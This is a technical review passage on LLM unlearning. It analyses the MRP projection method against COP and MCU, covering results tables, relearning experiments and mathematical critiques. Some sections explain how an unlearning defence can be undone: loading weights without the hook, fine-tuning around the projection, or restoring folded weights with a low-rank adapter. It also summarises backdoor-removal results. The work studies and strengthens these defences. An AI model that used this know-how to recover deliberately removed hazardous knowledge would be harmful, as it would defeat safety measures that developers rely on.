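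In step 3, standard PCA first subtracts the average of the remainders, so it picks up what distinguishes biology questions from one another and may miss a component they all share. To remove the shared component too, an implementer can skip the subtraction. Wu and colleagues expect a few directions to be enough because earlier work suggests that a task's representations are sparse and low-rank, meaning they occupy few dimensions.

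### Why old and new projections have to merge

It might seem simpler to give each request its own projection and apply them in order. A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Let a hidden state be $(x, y)$, and suppose that the biology request removes the direction $(1, 0)$:

$$(x, y) \rightarrow (0, y)$$

A chemistry request then removes the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The component of $(0, y)$ along this direction is the vector $(y/2, y/2)$, and subtracting it gives

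$$(0, y) \rightarrow \left(-\tfrac{y}{2},\ \tfrac{y}{2}\right)$$

The biology direction is no longer empty because it now carries $y$. The old value $x$ hasn't come back, since the result doesn't depend on it. But later layers that read this direction receive a signal again, and if $y$ is correlated with $x$, that signal contains some of the forgotten information. The two projections combined are also not a projection, because applying both a second time halves the vector, and a projection would leave it unchanged.

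Merging avoids this. QR decomposition keeps $(1, 0)$, removes the part of $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ that lies along $(1, 0)$, and rescales the rest to $(0, 1)$. A single projection then removes both directions. In two dimensions this leaves nothing, but a hidden state with a third entry $z$ would become $(0, 0, z)$, which satisfies both requests and leaves $z$ unchanged.

*Null It Out* (2020), a paper on removing protected attributes from a model's representations, takes the same precaution. Its algorithm collects all the directions to be removed and recomputes a single projection that removes them together, instead of multiplying successive projections.

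As the example shows, the old directions are guaranteed to stay empty only if the new ones are perpendicular to them or a single projection covers both, although Wu and colleagues claim that projecting a vector a second time will not restore forgotten information. It also helps to subtract the old directions from the new forget states before PCA, as Belieni and colleagues do in their method, because the leading components may otherwise largely repeat directions that $Q$ already contains.

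Merging protects earlier requests at the start of each round, but training can weaken the protection. In the published algorithm, gradient steps update every row of the merged $Q$, including the old ones. The loss contains only the current forget set and the retain set, so it does not penalise changes that move old rows away from the directions they used to remove. This drift did little harm in Wu and colleagues' experiments, where accuracy on the forgotten subjects stayed low. Freezing the old rows and keeping the new ones perpendicular to them would prevent it.

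Belieni and colleagues' method, Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), does keep the old directions fixed, though it edits the model's weights rather than its hidden states. For each linear layer, it stores a matrix $V$ whose perpendicular columns span the main inputs that earlier forget sets produced. It then replaces each gradient $G$ with

$$\tilde{G} = G\,(I - VV^\top)$$

For any input $x$ in the span of $V$, $\tilde{G}x = 0$, so a step along $\tilde{G}$ doesn't change the layer's response to $x$. Belieni and colleagues prove that the model's output on a forgotten example stays exactly the same through all later requests if every layer input for that example lies in the protected span and every trained weight obeys the constraint. In practice the guarantee is approximate, because the stored basis leaves out the weaker directions and doesn't cover paraphrases of the forgotten text.

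### Training the projection

The starting directions come from geometry alone, and training adjusts them according to their effect on the model's answers. With $L$ for the ordinary cross-entropy loss of the projected model, the developer minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = -L(D_f) + 1.2\,L(D_r)$$

The left-hand term is gradient ascent, which can destroy a model when it can change all the weights, but here it can change only $Q$. As long as the rows of $Q$ have length 1, no entry can exceed 1, and deleting a few directions can do only limited damage. Wu and colleagues require the factor on the retain loss to be above 1 so that the objective favours the retain set when the two terms conflict.

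The rows may not keep their length, however. $I - Q^\top Q$ is a projection only if the rows of $Q$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and ordinary gradient steps preserve neither property. The published algorithm restores them only when the next request arrives, which means never for the last request. Suppose that one row has drifted to length $s$ while staying perpendicular to the others. The map then multiplies the component along this row by

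$$1 - s^2$$

instead of by zero. At $s = 0.95$, about 10% of the component survives. At $s = 1.05$, about 10% survives with its sign reversed. If this happens to every row, the map has an inverse, and MRP loses the property that is the basis for calling it irreversible.

Such drift is plausible at these settings. In a row of length 1 with 4,096 entries, a typical entry is about 0.016. AdamW can move an entry by roughly the learning rate, 0.0002, at each step, so about 80 steps in the same direction would move it by its own size. Two epochs over a thousand examples in batches of five take 400 steps.

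Applying QR decomposition to $Q$ after every optimiser step fixes this and takes little compute. Correcting the gradient beforehand would not be enough. Belieni and colleagues explain that Adam rescales each entry separately and weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly, acts outside the gradient, so a constraint of this kind has to apply to the resulting step.

### Results across successive requests

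Wu and colleagues tested the method on the text-only questions in ScienceQA, with 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. The requests were to forget physics, chemistry, biology and earth science, in random order, and the retain set consisted of language science and social science. For each subject $t$, they convert accuracy into a score:

$$S_t = \frac{ACC_t - ACC_t^{low}}{ACC_t^{up} - ACC_t^{low}}$$

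Here $ACC_t^{up}$ is the original model's accuracy and $ACC_t^{low}$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The overall score is the average for the retained subjects minus the average for the forgotten ones, $S_{ret} - S_{unl}$. The original model scores 0, and a model that guesses randomly on the forgotten subjects but answers the retained ones as before scores 1.

The comparison methods include EUL (Efficient Unlearning method for LLMs), which trains extra layers placed after the MLP blocks, and O3, the only one built for successive requests. O3 freezes the model and learns the deletions in a LoRA adapter, which a detector switches on when a prompt resembles forgotten data. The table gives the scores for LLaMA2-7B, averaged over three runs.

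| Method | After 1 request | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | All four subjects at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.585 | 0.603 | 0.529 | 0.387 | 0.675 |
| EUL | 0.577 | 0.428 | 0.418 | 0.208 | 0.634 |
| NPO | 0.982 | 0.327 | 0.204 | 0.172 | 0.943 |
| RMU | 0.777 | 0.330 | 0.108 | 0.104 | 0.767 |
| O3 | 0.889 | 0.784 | 0.793 | 0.785 | 0.878 |
| MRP | 0.950 | 0.878 | 0.896 | 0.905 | 0.988 |

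In the paper's body text, MRP's last two scores are 0.812 and 0.888. These conflict with the scores in this table and the ablation tables, which agree with one another.

MRP's advantage comes mostly from handling requests that arrive one after another. NPO scored higher on the first request and came close when all four subjects arrived together, but its score dropped to 0.327 after the second request. After four requests, the MRP model's accuracy on the forgotten subjects was 0.30, against 0.31 for guessing, so its forgetting was about as complete as the score can measure. The 0.1 missing from its score must therefore come from the retained subjects, which lost roughly a tenth of their margin over chance.

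Wu and colleagues repeated the test on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, and with WMDP as the forget data. The three WMDP requests covered biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and the retain set again came from ScienceQA.

| Method | WMDP: after 1 request | WMDP: after 3 | WMDP: all at once | Qwen: after 1 request | Qwen: after 4 | Qwen: all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.663 | 0.650 | 0.843 | 0.849 | 0.271 | 0.831 |
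| EUL | 0.849 | 0.297 | 0.790 | 0.916 | 0.569 | 0.925 |
| NPO | 0.838 | 0.265 | 0.895 | 0.946 | 0.407 | 0.921 |
| RMU | 0.892 | 0.264 | 0.872 | 0.945 | 0.429 | 0.953 |
| O3 | 0.779 | 0.810 | 0.817 | 0.684 | 0.762 | 0.829 |
| MRP | 0.905 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 0.964 | 0.939 | 0.975 |

The pattern is the same. When all the WMDP data arrived at once, MRP and NPO differed by only 0.007, far less than the variation between runs.

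A developer may not be able to keep the original retain data for years. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained with only one of the two retained subjects and tested on the other. After four requests, MRP scored 0.836 when trained on language science and 0.792 when trained on social science. O3, the best of the other methods, scored 0.710 and 0.675. Forgetting was weaker than before, with accuracy on the forgotten subjects at about 0.4.

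These tests are easier than many real unlearning requests because the forgotten and retained subjects are very different. A projection could score well by removing whatever marks a question as natural science. It would be harder to forget genetics while keeping the rest of biology, or to forget hazardous virology while keeping ordinary medicine. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, even the most successful method lost the most on the retain set closest in meaning to the forget set. Wu and colleagues' relearning experiment uses a single category within biology, but it tests whether forgetting lasts.

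### How much each design choice contributes

MRP trains only 65,536 parameters, which Wu and colleagues round to 0.1 million. Four requests with two rows each give eight rows per layer, and MRP uses two layers, with 4,096 entries in each row. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, which they ran with LoRA, trained 4.2 million parameters, O3 trained 20 million and EUL 33.7 million. The saving in time is smaller. A batch took 0.71 seconds with MRP, 0.73 with NPO, 0.89 with RMU and 1.64 with O3, the slowest.

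To test the initialisation, Wu and colleagues replaced it with random directions. Training then needed five epochs instead of two to reach its best result, and the scores were still lower. The geometric initialisation scored 0.950 against 0.881 for random directions after one request, and 0.905 against 0.655 after four. This supports the geometric initialisation, particularly for long sequences of requests. Inserting the initial directions without any training would be just as informative, because it would show how much of the forgetting comes from the geometry and how much from the loss.

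They also varied the number of new dimensions per request and the number of projected layers, changing one and keeping the other at two.

| Setting | After 1 request | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | All four subjects at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension | 0.445 | 0.669 | 0.603 | 0.591 | 0.454 |
| 2 dimensions, 2 layers (default) | 0.950 | 0.878 | 0.896 | 0.905 | 0.988 |
| 3 dimensions | 1.113 | 0.876 | 0.863 | 0.901 | 0.982 |
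| 4 dimensions | 1.223 | 0.853 | 0.855 | 0.884 | 1.016 |
| 1 layer | 0.480 | 0.863 | 0.838 | 0.890 | 0.897 |
| 3 layers | 0.668 | 0.804 | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.962 |
| 4 layers | 0.755 | 0.835 | 0.881 | 0.855 | 0.944 |

One dimension per request is clearly too few. Using more than two hardly changes the scores after four requests, so two is the smallest number that works.

The case for two layers is weaker. After four requests, one layer did nearly as well as two, and the large differences after a single request follow no consistent order. The layers were chosen at random in each run, so the comparison can't separate the effect of their number from that of their position. The reported spreads are little help in judging the differences, because they show half a standard deviation over three runs, and the same default result of 0.905 has spreads of 0.041, 0.079 and 0.046 in three tables. Trying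 several layer positions on a new model is safer than assuming that two random ones will work.

If the default run on all four school subjects at once also used two dimensions per request, then deleting two directions at each of two layers was enough to bring accuracy on those subjects close to chance. Two directions can hardly hold all the separate facts in four subjects. They more likely carry something the answers have in common, such as a signal used to identify the kind of question or to convert stored knowledge into an answer letter. The facts themselves could then remain elsewhere in the hidden state.

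### What a score above 1 may mean

The score after one request was 1.113 with three dimensions and 1.223 with four. A score above 1 means that either accuracy on the retained subjects rose above the original model's or accuracy on the forgotten subject fell below chance. Wu and colleagues don't report which happened in these settings. If accuracy on the retained subjects didn't change, guessing gave 0.31, and the original accuracy on the forgotten subject was 0.64, as it was for biology, a score of 1.223 would correspond to an accuracy of about 0.24 on that subject.

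That would not be better forgetting, because a model that has lost a subject should do as well as random guessing. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) also uses this target. Wu and colleagues apply this standard to O3 and treat its accuracy of 0.27 as a sign of damage.

Chance could account for part of the excess. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) calculates that the accuracy of guessing on about 184 four-option questions has a standard deviation of 0.032. Using the figures above, that is about 0.1 on Wu and colleagues' scale, which is enough to explain 1.113. Chance is a less convincing explanation for 1.223, because the three runs at that setting gave similar results.

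The training loss offers another explanation, because the forget term rewards the model for doing worse than guessing. On a four-option question, guessing gives a loss of about 1.4, while giving the correct letter a probability of only 1% gives a loss of 4.6. A projection with more dimensions has more freedom to lower the correct letter's probability. To do this consistently on new questions, the model must be able to tell which letter is correct, so it must still have the knowledge.

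Accuracy below random guessing could also have a harmless cause. The ScienceQA questions have different numbers of options, so a model with no knowledge of the subject could score that low by always answering (D), which is wrong on every question with only two or three options.

Ranking the options can help tell these cases apart. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, gives the model four options and records how often it ranks the correct one last. If this happens much more than a quarter of the time, the model is probably avoiding an answer it knows. The options should be in random order so that a fixed preference for one letter doesn't distort the count. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* runs a related check by training a linear classifier to predict the correct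 answer from the model's output scores. If the knowledge no longer reaches the output, the classifier should do no better than chance.

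## Whether the projection survives fine-tuning

MRP lowers a model's accuracy on forgotten subjects to near chance without changing any of its original weights. Wu and colleagues tested whether the forgetting lasts by running a relearning attack on one category of biology questions from ScienceQA.

### The relearning experiment

The model first unlearned the category "Genes to traits" and was then fine-tuned for five epochs on two other categories, "Classification" and "Heredity". The attacker trains on related material but never sees the forgotten questions. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.35 here, and most of the methods had brought accuracy below 0.4 before the attack. One epoch of fine-tuning raised accuracy above 0.45 for most methods other than MRP. After five epochs, accuracy was about 0.506 for those methods and 0.383 for MRP.

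If the original model answered this category as accurately as it answered biology in general (0.640), the other methods ended a little more than halfway back from chance to the original accuracy, and MRP about a tenth of the way. The sample is probably small, since this is one category in a test set of 2,000 questions. With 100 questions, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.05, so MRP's 0.383 would be indistinguishable from guessing, and a gap of 0.12 between two methods would be suggestive at best. Several methods ended near 0.5, though, which makes the gap between them and MRP more credible.

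MRP doesn't change the weights, so it can't have removed the knowledge from them, although Wu and colleagues infer that it removes knowledge the other methods merely mask. The low accuracy must come from the projection continuing to block the knowledge, and the experiment tests how well it keeps doing so during fine-tuning.

Wu and colleagues report accuracy for the forgotten category, Genes to traits, and for the retain set, but not for Classification and Heredity, the attacker's own training material. Retain accuracy rose during the attack, so the fine-tuning did change the models. But if the MRP model also failed to learn Classification and Heredity, the projection may make biology in general hard to learn. If it learned them as well as the other models did and still failed on Genes to traits, that would be much better evidence of specific and lasting forgetting.

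The experiment also has no reference model that was never trained on Genes to traits. Heredity is close to that topic, so such a model might learn enough from text on Heredity to answer some questions about Genes to traits. Part of the rise to 0.506 could be this kind of new learning. A reference model might even end above 0.383, which would mean the projection was preventing the model from learning things that the attacker's text teaches.

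Wu and colleagues describe the attack's data and length but don't state which parameters it trained, and the result means something different in each case:

- If the attack went on training whatever each method had trained, it could adjust 4.2 million numbers in the models that used LoRA and only 16,384 in MRP's (two rows of 4,096 entries at each of two layers). The comparison would then be lopsided.
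- If it attached the same adapters to every model and kept $Q$ fixed, it tested whether training can find a way around the projection.
- If it trained $Q$ together with other weights, the attack could have undone the defence by shrinking the rows, because $P$ becomes the identity when $Q$ is zero. An accuracy of 0.383 would then be more impressive.

Anyone who reruns the experiment with the released code should start by printing the list of parameters that the optimiser receives.

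Work on much smaller models gives a reason to expect fine-tuning to recover unlearned knowledge. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) uses networks simple enough for researchers to see how they encode individual logical clauses. After gradient ascent erased one clause, fine-tuning on data that did not contain it made it detectable again. The same happened with task vectors, which calculate how training on the forget data would change the weights and subtract that change. Both methods had left most of the encoding in place. A third method, based on distillation (training a model to imitate another's outputs), made the clause hard to relearn even from data that included it. MRP leaves the whole encoding in the weights, so on this evidence its resistance to relearning would have to come from the projection alone.

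No independent group appears to have published a replication of the MRP experiment or an attack designed for MRP. *RepSelect* (2026) shows what such an attack could look like against a different defence that works on representations. The attacker estimates the defence's directions from the relearning data and applies the matching transformation before each gradient step. *RepSelect* tested this attack for ten epochs on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, using WMDP's biology questions and BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful requests. The attack recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did, so an attack designed for a specific defence isn't necessarily stronger. With MRP, an attacker who has the model's files would not need to estimate anything, because the files include $Q$.

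### When the projection is only approximate

The algebraic argument for irreversibility needs an exact projection. Take hidden states with three entries and let $Q$ have the single row $(0, 0, 1)$, so that $P$ deletes the third entry. Two states that differ only in that entry become identical:

$$(2, 1, 3) \rightarrow (2, 1, 0), \qquad (2, 1, -3) \rightarrow (2, 1, 0)$$

No later layer can tell from this vector which of the two it came from, whatever training the layer gets.

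Now suppose training has left the row at length 0.95. The map multiplies the third entry by $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$, giving $(2, 1, 0.29)$ and $(2, 1, -0.29)$. The entry is smaller, but its sign is as easy to read as before because a network's computations add almost no noise. A later layer can offset the shrinkage by giving that entry a weight about ten times as large.

A row can also turn without changing length. The table adds the case of a row of length 1 tilted by 10 degrees towards the first axis.

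| Row of $Q$ | $(2, 1, 3)$ becomes | $(2, 1, -3)$ becomes | Distance between the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Length 0.95 | (2, 1, 0.29) | (2, 1, −0.29) | 0.59 |
| Tilted by 10 degrees | (1.43, 1, −0.25) | (2.45, 1, −0.43) | 1.04 |

The tilted row gives a valid projection with no inverse, but it keeps the two states further apart than the shortened row does. Most of the difference between the states is now in the first entry. QR decomposition would correct the shortened row but not change the tilted one. A developer who lets customers fine-tune the model therefore has to freeze $Q$ as well as keep its rows perpendicular and of length 1.

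With several rows, the singular values of $Q$ show how far the map is from a projection. If they are $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$, there are $k$ perpendicular directions along which the map multiplies a hidden state by

$$1 - \sigma_i^2$$

and the map has an inverse unless at least one $\sigma_i$ is exactly 1. Gradient steps would hit that value only by accident, so without a final correction the map that MRP delivers almost certainly has an inverse.

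How much this matters depends on the size of the drift. If the singular values of the final $Q$ were between 0.999 and 1.001, at most about 0.2% of each removed component would remain. Wu and colleagues' released code may also contain a correction that the printed algorithm lacks. Computing the singular values would reveal a small drift or a correction. Some residue is unavoidable because $Ph$ is computed in low-precision arithmetic, which Belieni and colleagues note leaves a little behind in each of their projected updates.

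The mathematics in the MRP paper has another gap, which turns out to be harmless. Wu and colleagues define a projection as any matrix with $P^2 = P$, and their Lemma 3.1 states that every such matrix has the form $I - Q^\top Q$, where the rows of $Q$ are perpendicular and have length 1. This is true only of symmetric matrices. A counterexample is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

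which sends $(x, y)$ to $(x + y, 0)$ and changes nothing when applied again. It satisfies the definition, but it isn't symmetric, and $I - Q^\top Q$ always is. MRP doesn't depend on the general statement. It starts from $Q$ and constructs $P$, and the next lemma correctly proves that the result is an orthogonal projection.

### Loading the weights without the projection

Even an exact projection protects a model only when it is applied. The published algorithm attaches $P$ through a hook, a function that the software calls to alter the output of part of the network after that output is computed. Anyone who loads the weights without the hook gets the original model back.

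Belieni and colleagues raise this objection to O3, one of the methods that MRP outperformed, because O3 leaves the targeted information in the base weights. They also raise it to CURaTE, which refuses any query that resembles a stored deletion request. The objection applies equally to MRP. *CRISP* (2025), which proposes a more persistent way to unlearn concepts, gives the same reason for doubting run-time interventions in models with public weights. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) does so for image generators and adds that three such methods made generation 14.4% to 125.8% slower. Speed is hardly a concern for MRP, because its projection needs very little computation.

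*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that methods that intervene only at inference never produce unlearned weights, so they provide no evidence of deletion in the parameters. An auditor who compared an MRP model's original weights before and after unlearning would find them identical. The auditor could confirm that the provider had installed a projection, but would have to trust the provider to run it on every request.

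If the provider keeps the weights private, customers can't remove the hook, so the question is what fine-tuning can do while the projection stays in place.

### Getting past a projection that stays in place

During training, the gradient travels backwards through the network and shows each layer how to change its output. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the projected state $Ph$. Since $P$ is symmetric, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to $h$ as

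$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L} = P^\top g = Pg$$

The layers before the projection thus get no gradient along the removed directions, where $P$ would delete anything they wrote, but they get the full gradient along all the others. With two rows in $Q$, 4,094 of the 4,096 dimensions in LLaMA2-7B still carry gradient. So a frozen projection doesn't limit training in general, but it restricts what the earlier layers learn to the directions that pass through.

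Recovery is quickest if the knowledge already has a copy in one of those directions, because then only the later layers have to change. The MRP objective does little to prevent such copies, since it measures nothing except the model's answers. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, make the underlying point precise. Let $W$ be the final matrix, which turns the last hidden state into a score for every token. They call a direction $v$ of length 1 $\varepsilon$-insensitive if

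$$\inf_{\lambda}\ \|Wv - \lambda \mathbf{1}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. In words, moving the hidden state along $v$ raises or lowers all the scores by almost the same amount, and the conversion to probabilities cancels a shift that all tokens share. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, information along $v$ has no effect on the output, and the hidden state can still hold any amount of it.

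For MRP, this means that if a copy of the forgotten knowledge lies along a direction that the later layers do not use, deleting it would not change the loss, so training would not turn $Q$ towards it. The starting directions come from PCA rather than from the loss and might capture such a copy, but there are only two per request. An attacker who fine-tunes the later layers can make them use that direction again.

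The form of the questions makes this more likely. Wu and colleagues trained and tested MRP on prompts that ask for the letter of the correct option, in both ScienceQA and WMDP. Reisizadeh and colleagues observe that a method can ruin multiple-choice accuracy just by disturbing the ranking of a few tokens at one position. The model may still be able to give the facts when it has to write out its answer. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that, in models that process images and text, the effect of run-time interventions often depends on the input and may not carry over to different queries. A free-form version of the Genes to traits questions would be an easy test that requires no fine-tuning.

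Experiments on backdoors show that a few directions can fail badly to capture a behaviour. A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone trains into a model so that a trigger in the input produces the output they want. *InstantForget* (2026) tried to remove backdoors by projection for four kinds of image trigger, with three random seeds and 54 settings of the projection. The table gives the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor still worked at the best setting.

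| Trigger | Backdoor still works |
|---|---|
| BadNets (a small patch) | 13.9% |
| WaNet (a slight warping of the image) | 68.3% |
| Blended (a faint overlay) | 88.8% |
| SIG (a wave pattern) | 94.1% |

Accuracy on clean images fell by at most about two percentage points, so the projections were mild, but the search had tried different ranks and strengths without finding a setting that worked for the last three triggers. *InstantForget* concludes that projection is useful as a diagnostic but unsafe as a way to unlearn. The result doesn't apply directly to MRP, because MRP also trains its directions and because the result concerns backdoors rather than factual knowledge. It does show that success on one kind of content is a poor guide to success on another.

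*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that adding or removing a concept vector at inference did not selectively remove hazardous knowledge from the language model Zephyr-7B. Scores on WMDP and MMLU either both stayed the same or both fell. This is weaker evidence against MRP than it may seem, because the vector raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and there was little reason to expect a direction related to truthfulness to contain knowledge of biology or cybersecurity.

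Knowledge can also come back after the projection if later layers write along the removed directions. A projection after layer 10 clears what the first ten layers wrote there, but the MLP block in layer 11 may store facts of its own, and the residual stream still carries the question. In ordinary use this doesn't seem to restore the answers, since MRP brought accuracy close to chance with projections at randomly chosen layers. Perhaps the later layers retrieve a fact only when they receive a signal that the projection has deleted. Fine-tuning could make them respond to a different signal. The attack on RMU by Hu and colleagues is a precedent, because much of the knowledge had survived outside the layer that RMU corrupted.

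If the projection were at the end of the network, no later layer could restore the removed information. But the final matrix could learn to read a copy of it from a direction that the projection keeps, and all the hidden states before the projection would still contain whatever the original model computed.

The two placements that Wu and colleagues describe also leave different amounts behind. Let $a$ be the stream after the attention block and $m$ the output of the MLP block. Projecting the whole layer's output gives

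$$h = P(a + m), \qquad Qh = 0$$

whereas projecting only the MLP output gives

$$h = a + Pm, \qquad Qh = Qa$$

In the three-dimensional example, let $a = (1, 1, 2)$ and $m = (1, 0, 1)$, which add up to $(2, 1, 3)$. Projecting the whole output gives $(2, 1, 0)$, but projecting only $m$ gives $(2, 1, 2)$, which leaves two thirds of the third entry that was supposed to be deleted. A developer can tell which version they have by checking whether the code attaches the hook to the layer or to the MLP block inside it.

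### Folding the projection into the weights

A developer who wants to publish the weights can try to make the projection part of them. This is easy if $P$ acts only on an MLP block's output. The block multiplies its neurons' activations by an output matrix $W_{out}$, so replacing that matrix with

$$W_{out}' = P\,W_{out}$$

gives exactly the same results as the hook. The hook is no longer needed, and nobody can get the old model back by leaving it out.

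The change is small, however. The part that folding deletes is

$$W_{out} - W_{out}' = Q^\top (Q\,W_{out})$$

which has a rank of at most $k$, the number of rows in $Q$. A LoRA adapter of rank $k$ therefore has the right shape to restore the matrix completely. For one request in LLaMA2-7B, whose MLP blocks have 11,008 neurons each, $QW_{out}$ has 22,016 entries per layer. An attacker without the original model would have to learn suitable values from data, but the neurons themselves still respond to the same inputs as before. That gives fine-tuning a large head start over learning the facts from nothing.

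Folding also removes a safeguard, because fine-tuning can then change the weights so that they write along the removed directions again. A frozen hook removes those directions at every forward pass, however much the weights have changed. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers is therefore better off keeping the hook, or applying $P$ to the weights again after each customer's training run. A developer who publishes the weights gains more from folding, since outsiders could delete the hook anyway.

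If $P$ acts on the whole residual stream, no single matrix can absorb it, because the vector $a$ reaches the end of the layer through a plain addition, with no weights to change. The closest alternative is to fold $P$ into every matrix that writes to the stream, namely the token embeddings and the output matrices of all attention and MLP blocks. If the blocks add no separate bias terms, the stream then never has a component along the removed directions, since $P(x + y) = Px + Py$. This also prevents later layers from writing along those directions, at least until someone fine-tunes them.

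This changes the model, though. The layers before the projection could originally use the removed directions for their own computations, and now they can't. The rescaling steps also divide each vector by a measure of its length, which changes when components are removed. The developer would have to measure forgetting and utility again, and probably train further.

*Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026) first applies a projection at inference in image and audio classifiers, then fine-tunes a small part of the network, typically the last layers that compute features, so that the projection is no longer needed. The loss penalises any component of the forget examples' features along the forget directions. This penalty acts directly only on the examples in the forget set, and it makes these components small, whereas folding makes them exactly zero.

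Once the projection is folded into every matrix that writes to the hidden state, an auditor can verify that $QW = 0$ for each one. This would be evidence that the matrices no longer write to the removed directions, but not that the model has lost the facts. Fine-tuning can still use any copies of the knowledge in other directions, which the check would not detect, and the unchanged matrices that determine when each neuron responds, which the check does not cover.

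The amount of fine-tuning needed to undo the projection may depend on which directions the developer chose. Xiao and colleagues argue that unlearning is easiest for an attacker to undo when it is concentrated in the dominant directions of a model's hidden states. MRP subtracts everything in the retain span from the forget states, then starts from the leading principal components of what remains, so its directions may be dominant or minor in the hidden states as a whole.

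## Choosing directions that relearning restores slowly

Xiao and colleagues base a method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), on this argument. MCU steers the changes made by unlearning into directions along which the model's activations vary little. The finished model contains no inserted projection, so someone who downloads it has no projection to delete. Any resistance to relearning has to come from the directions of the changes.

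### What relearning restores first

To find these directions, Xiao and colleagues recorded the output of every MLP block in Llama-3.1-8B at every token of a forget set about cybersecurity. They then ran PCA in each layer to get perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, ordered by the variance $\sigma_k^2$ of the outputs along them. A few dominant components held most of the variance, followed by a long tail of minor components.

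The researchers unlearned the forget set with gradient ascent, fine-tuned the model on four fifths of it, and compared the outputs at three stages: $h_o$ in the original model, $h_u$ after unlearning and $h_r$ after relearning. They computed two ratios for each direction:

$$\text{change}_k = \frac{|\langle h_u - h_o, v_k\rangle|}{\sum_j |\langle h_u - h_o, v_j\rangle|}, \qquad \text{recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o, v_k\rangle}$$

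The change ratio is the share of the total change from unlearning that falls along $v_k$. The recovery ratio is the fraction of the change along $v_k that relearning undoes. Suppose there are only two directions, and unlearning moves an output from 10 to 2 along the dominant one and from 1 to 0.5 along the minor one. The change ratios are then 94% and 6%. If relearning brings the outputs back to 9.6 and 0.6, the recovery ratios are 95% and 20%.

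The real model behaved much like this example. Most of the change was along the leading components, and relearning often undid more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along minor components. Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern with NPO and RMU, with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, and with only a quarter of the forget set.

The change ratio compares absolute distances, so a small value doesn't show that unlearning has left a minor component intact. According to the theory in the same paper, the squared change along $v_k$ is roughly proportional to $\sigma_k^2$, so unlearning would disturb every direction about equally relative to the normal spread of the outputs. The recovery ratio avoids this problem because it divides by the change along the same direction, but it becomes erratic where that change is close to zero.

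### How fast recovery should be

For $T$ steps of relearning, Xiao and colleagues derive

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where the constant $c$ includes the learning rate. The table shows the result for three directions and three lengths of attack.

| Variance along the direction | $cT = 0.03$ | Ten times more steps | A hundred times more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
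| 10 | 26% | 95% | 100% |
| 1 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The short attack restores almost all of the change along the direction with variance 100 and almost none along the direction with variance 1. An attack with a hundred times as many steps also restores 95% of the second change. If the formula is right, moving the changes into minor directions slows relearning by a factor that depends on the variances, but it doesn't make forgetting irreversible.

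A single linear layer shows where such a rate can come from. Suppose unlearning has introduced an error into the layer's weights along an input direction $v_k$. The error affects the output only in proportion to the input's component along $v_k$, and the gradient that corrects it contains the same component again. With learning rate $\eta$, each step therefore removes on average a fraction $\eta\sigma_k^2$ of the error, which leaves

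$$(1 - \eta\sigma_k^2)^T \approx \exp(-\eta\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

after $T$ steps. An attacker can't simply raise the learning rate until the minor directions recover quickly, because training becomes unstable along the dominant ones first.

The proof in the paper is less convincing than this simple case. Xiao and colleagues replace the network with a linear approximation around its original weights. They assume that a training step moves activations equally easily in every direction and that the attacker's text has the same dominant directions as the forget set. They then show that the squared gradient along $v_k$ is proportional to $\sigma_k^2$, and assert that recovery is exponential at that rate. But larger gradients don't by themselves mean faster recovery, since the dominant directions also have more change to undo. Under the same assumptions, an attack that pulled each activation straight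 back to its original value would restore all directions at the same speed.

The linear-layer argument avoids this gap, but it concerns the variance of a layer's inputs, while the measured components come from the outputs of MLP blocks. The linear approximation is also accurate only when the weights change little, and the attacks on the WMDP questions ran for 100 epochs. The formula is best treated as a plausible description of the measured pattern.

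### Whether the gradients average out

Xiao and colleagues also argue that minor directions would stay largely unrestored in a very long attack, because different training examples pull them in different ways. Let $a_k(x)$ be the component of example $x$ along $v_k$. They split it into a part $s_k$ that depends only on the example's context $z$, such as its topic, and a remainder peculiar to the example:

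$$a_k(x) = s_k(z) + \epsilon_k(x), \qquad \rho_k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_k)}{\sigma_k^2}$$

So $\rho_k$ is the share of the variance that examples from the same context have in common. When the attacker averages the gradients of $B$ examples, the common parts add up and the remainders largely cancel. The ratio of useful signal to noise is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{B\,\rho_k}{1-\rho_k}}$$

For a batch of 16, this is 12 if $\rho_k$ is 0.9 and only 0.4 if $\rho_k$ is 0.01.

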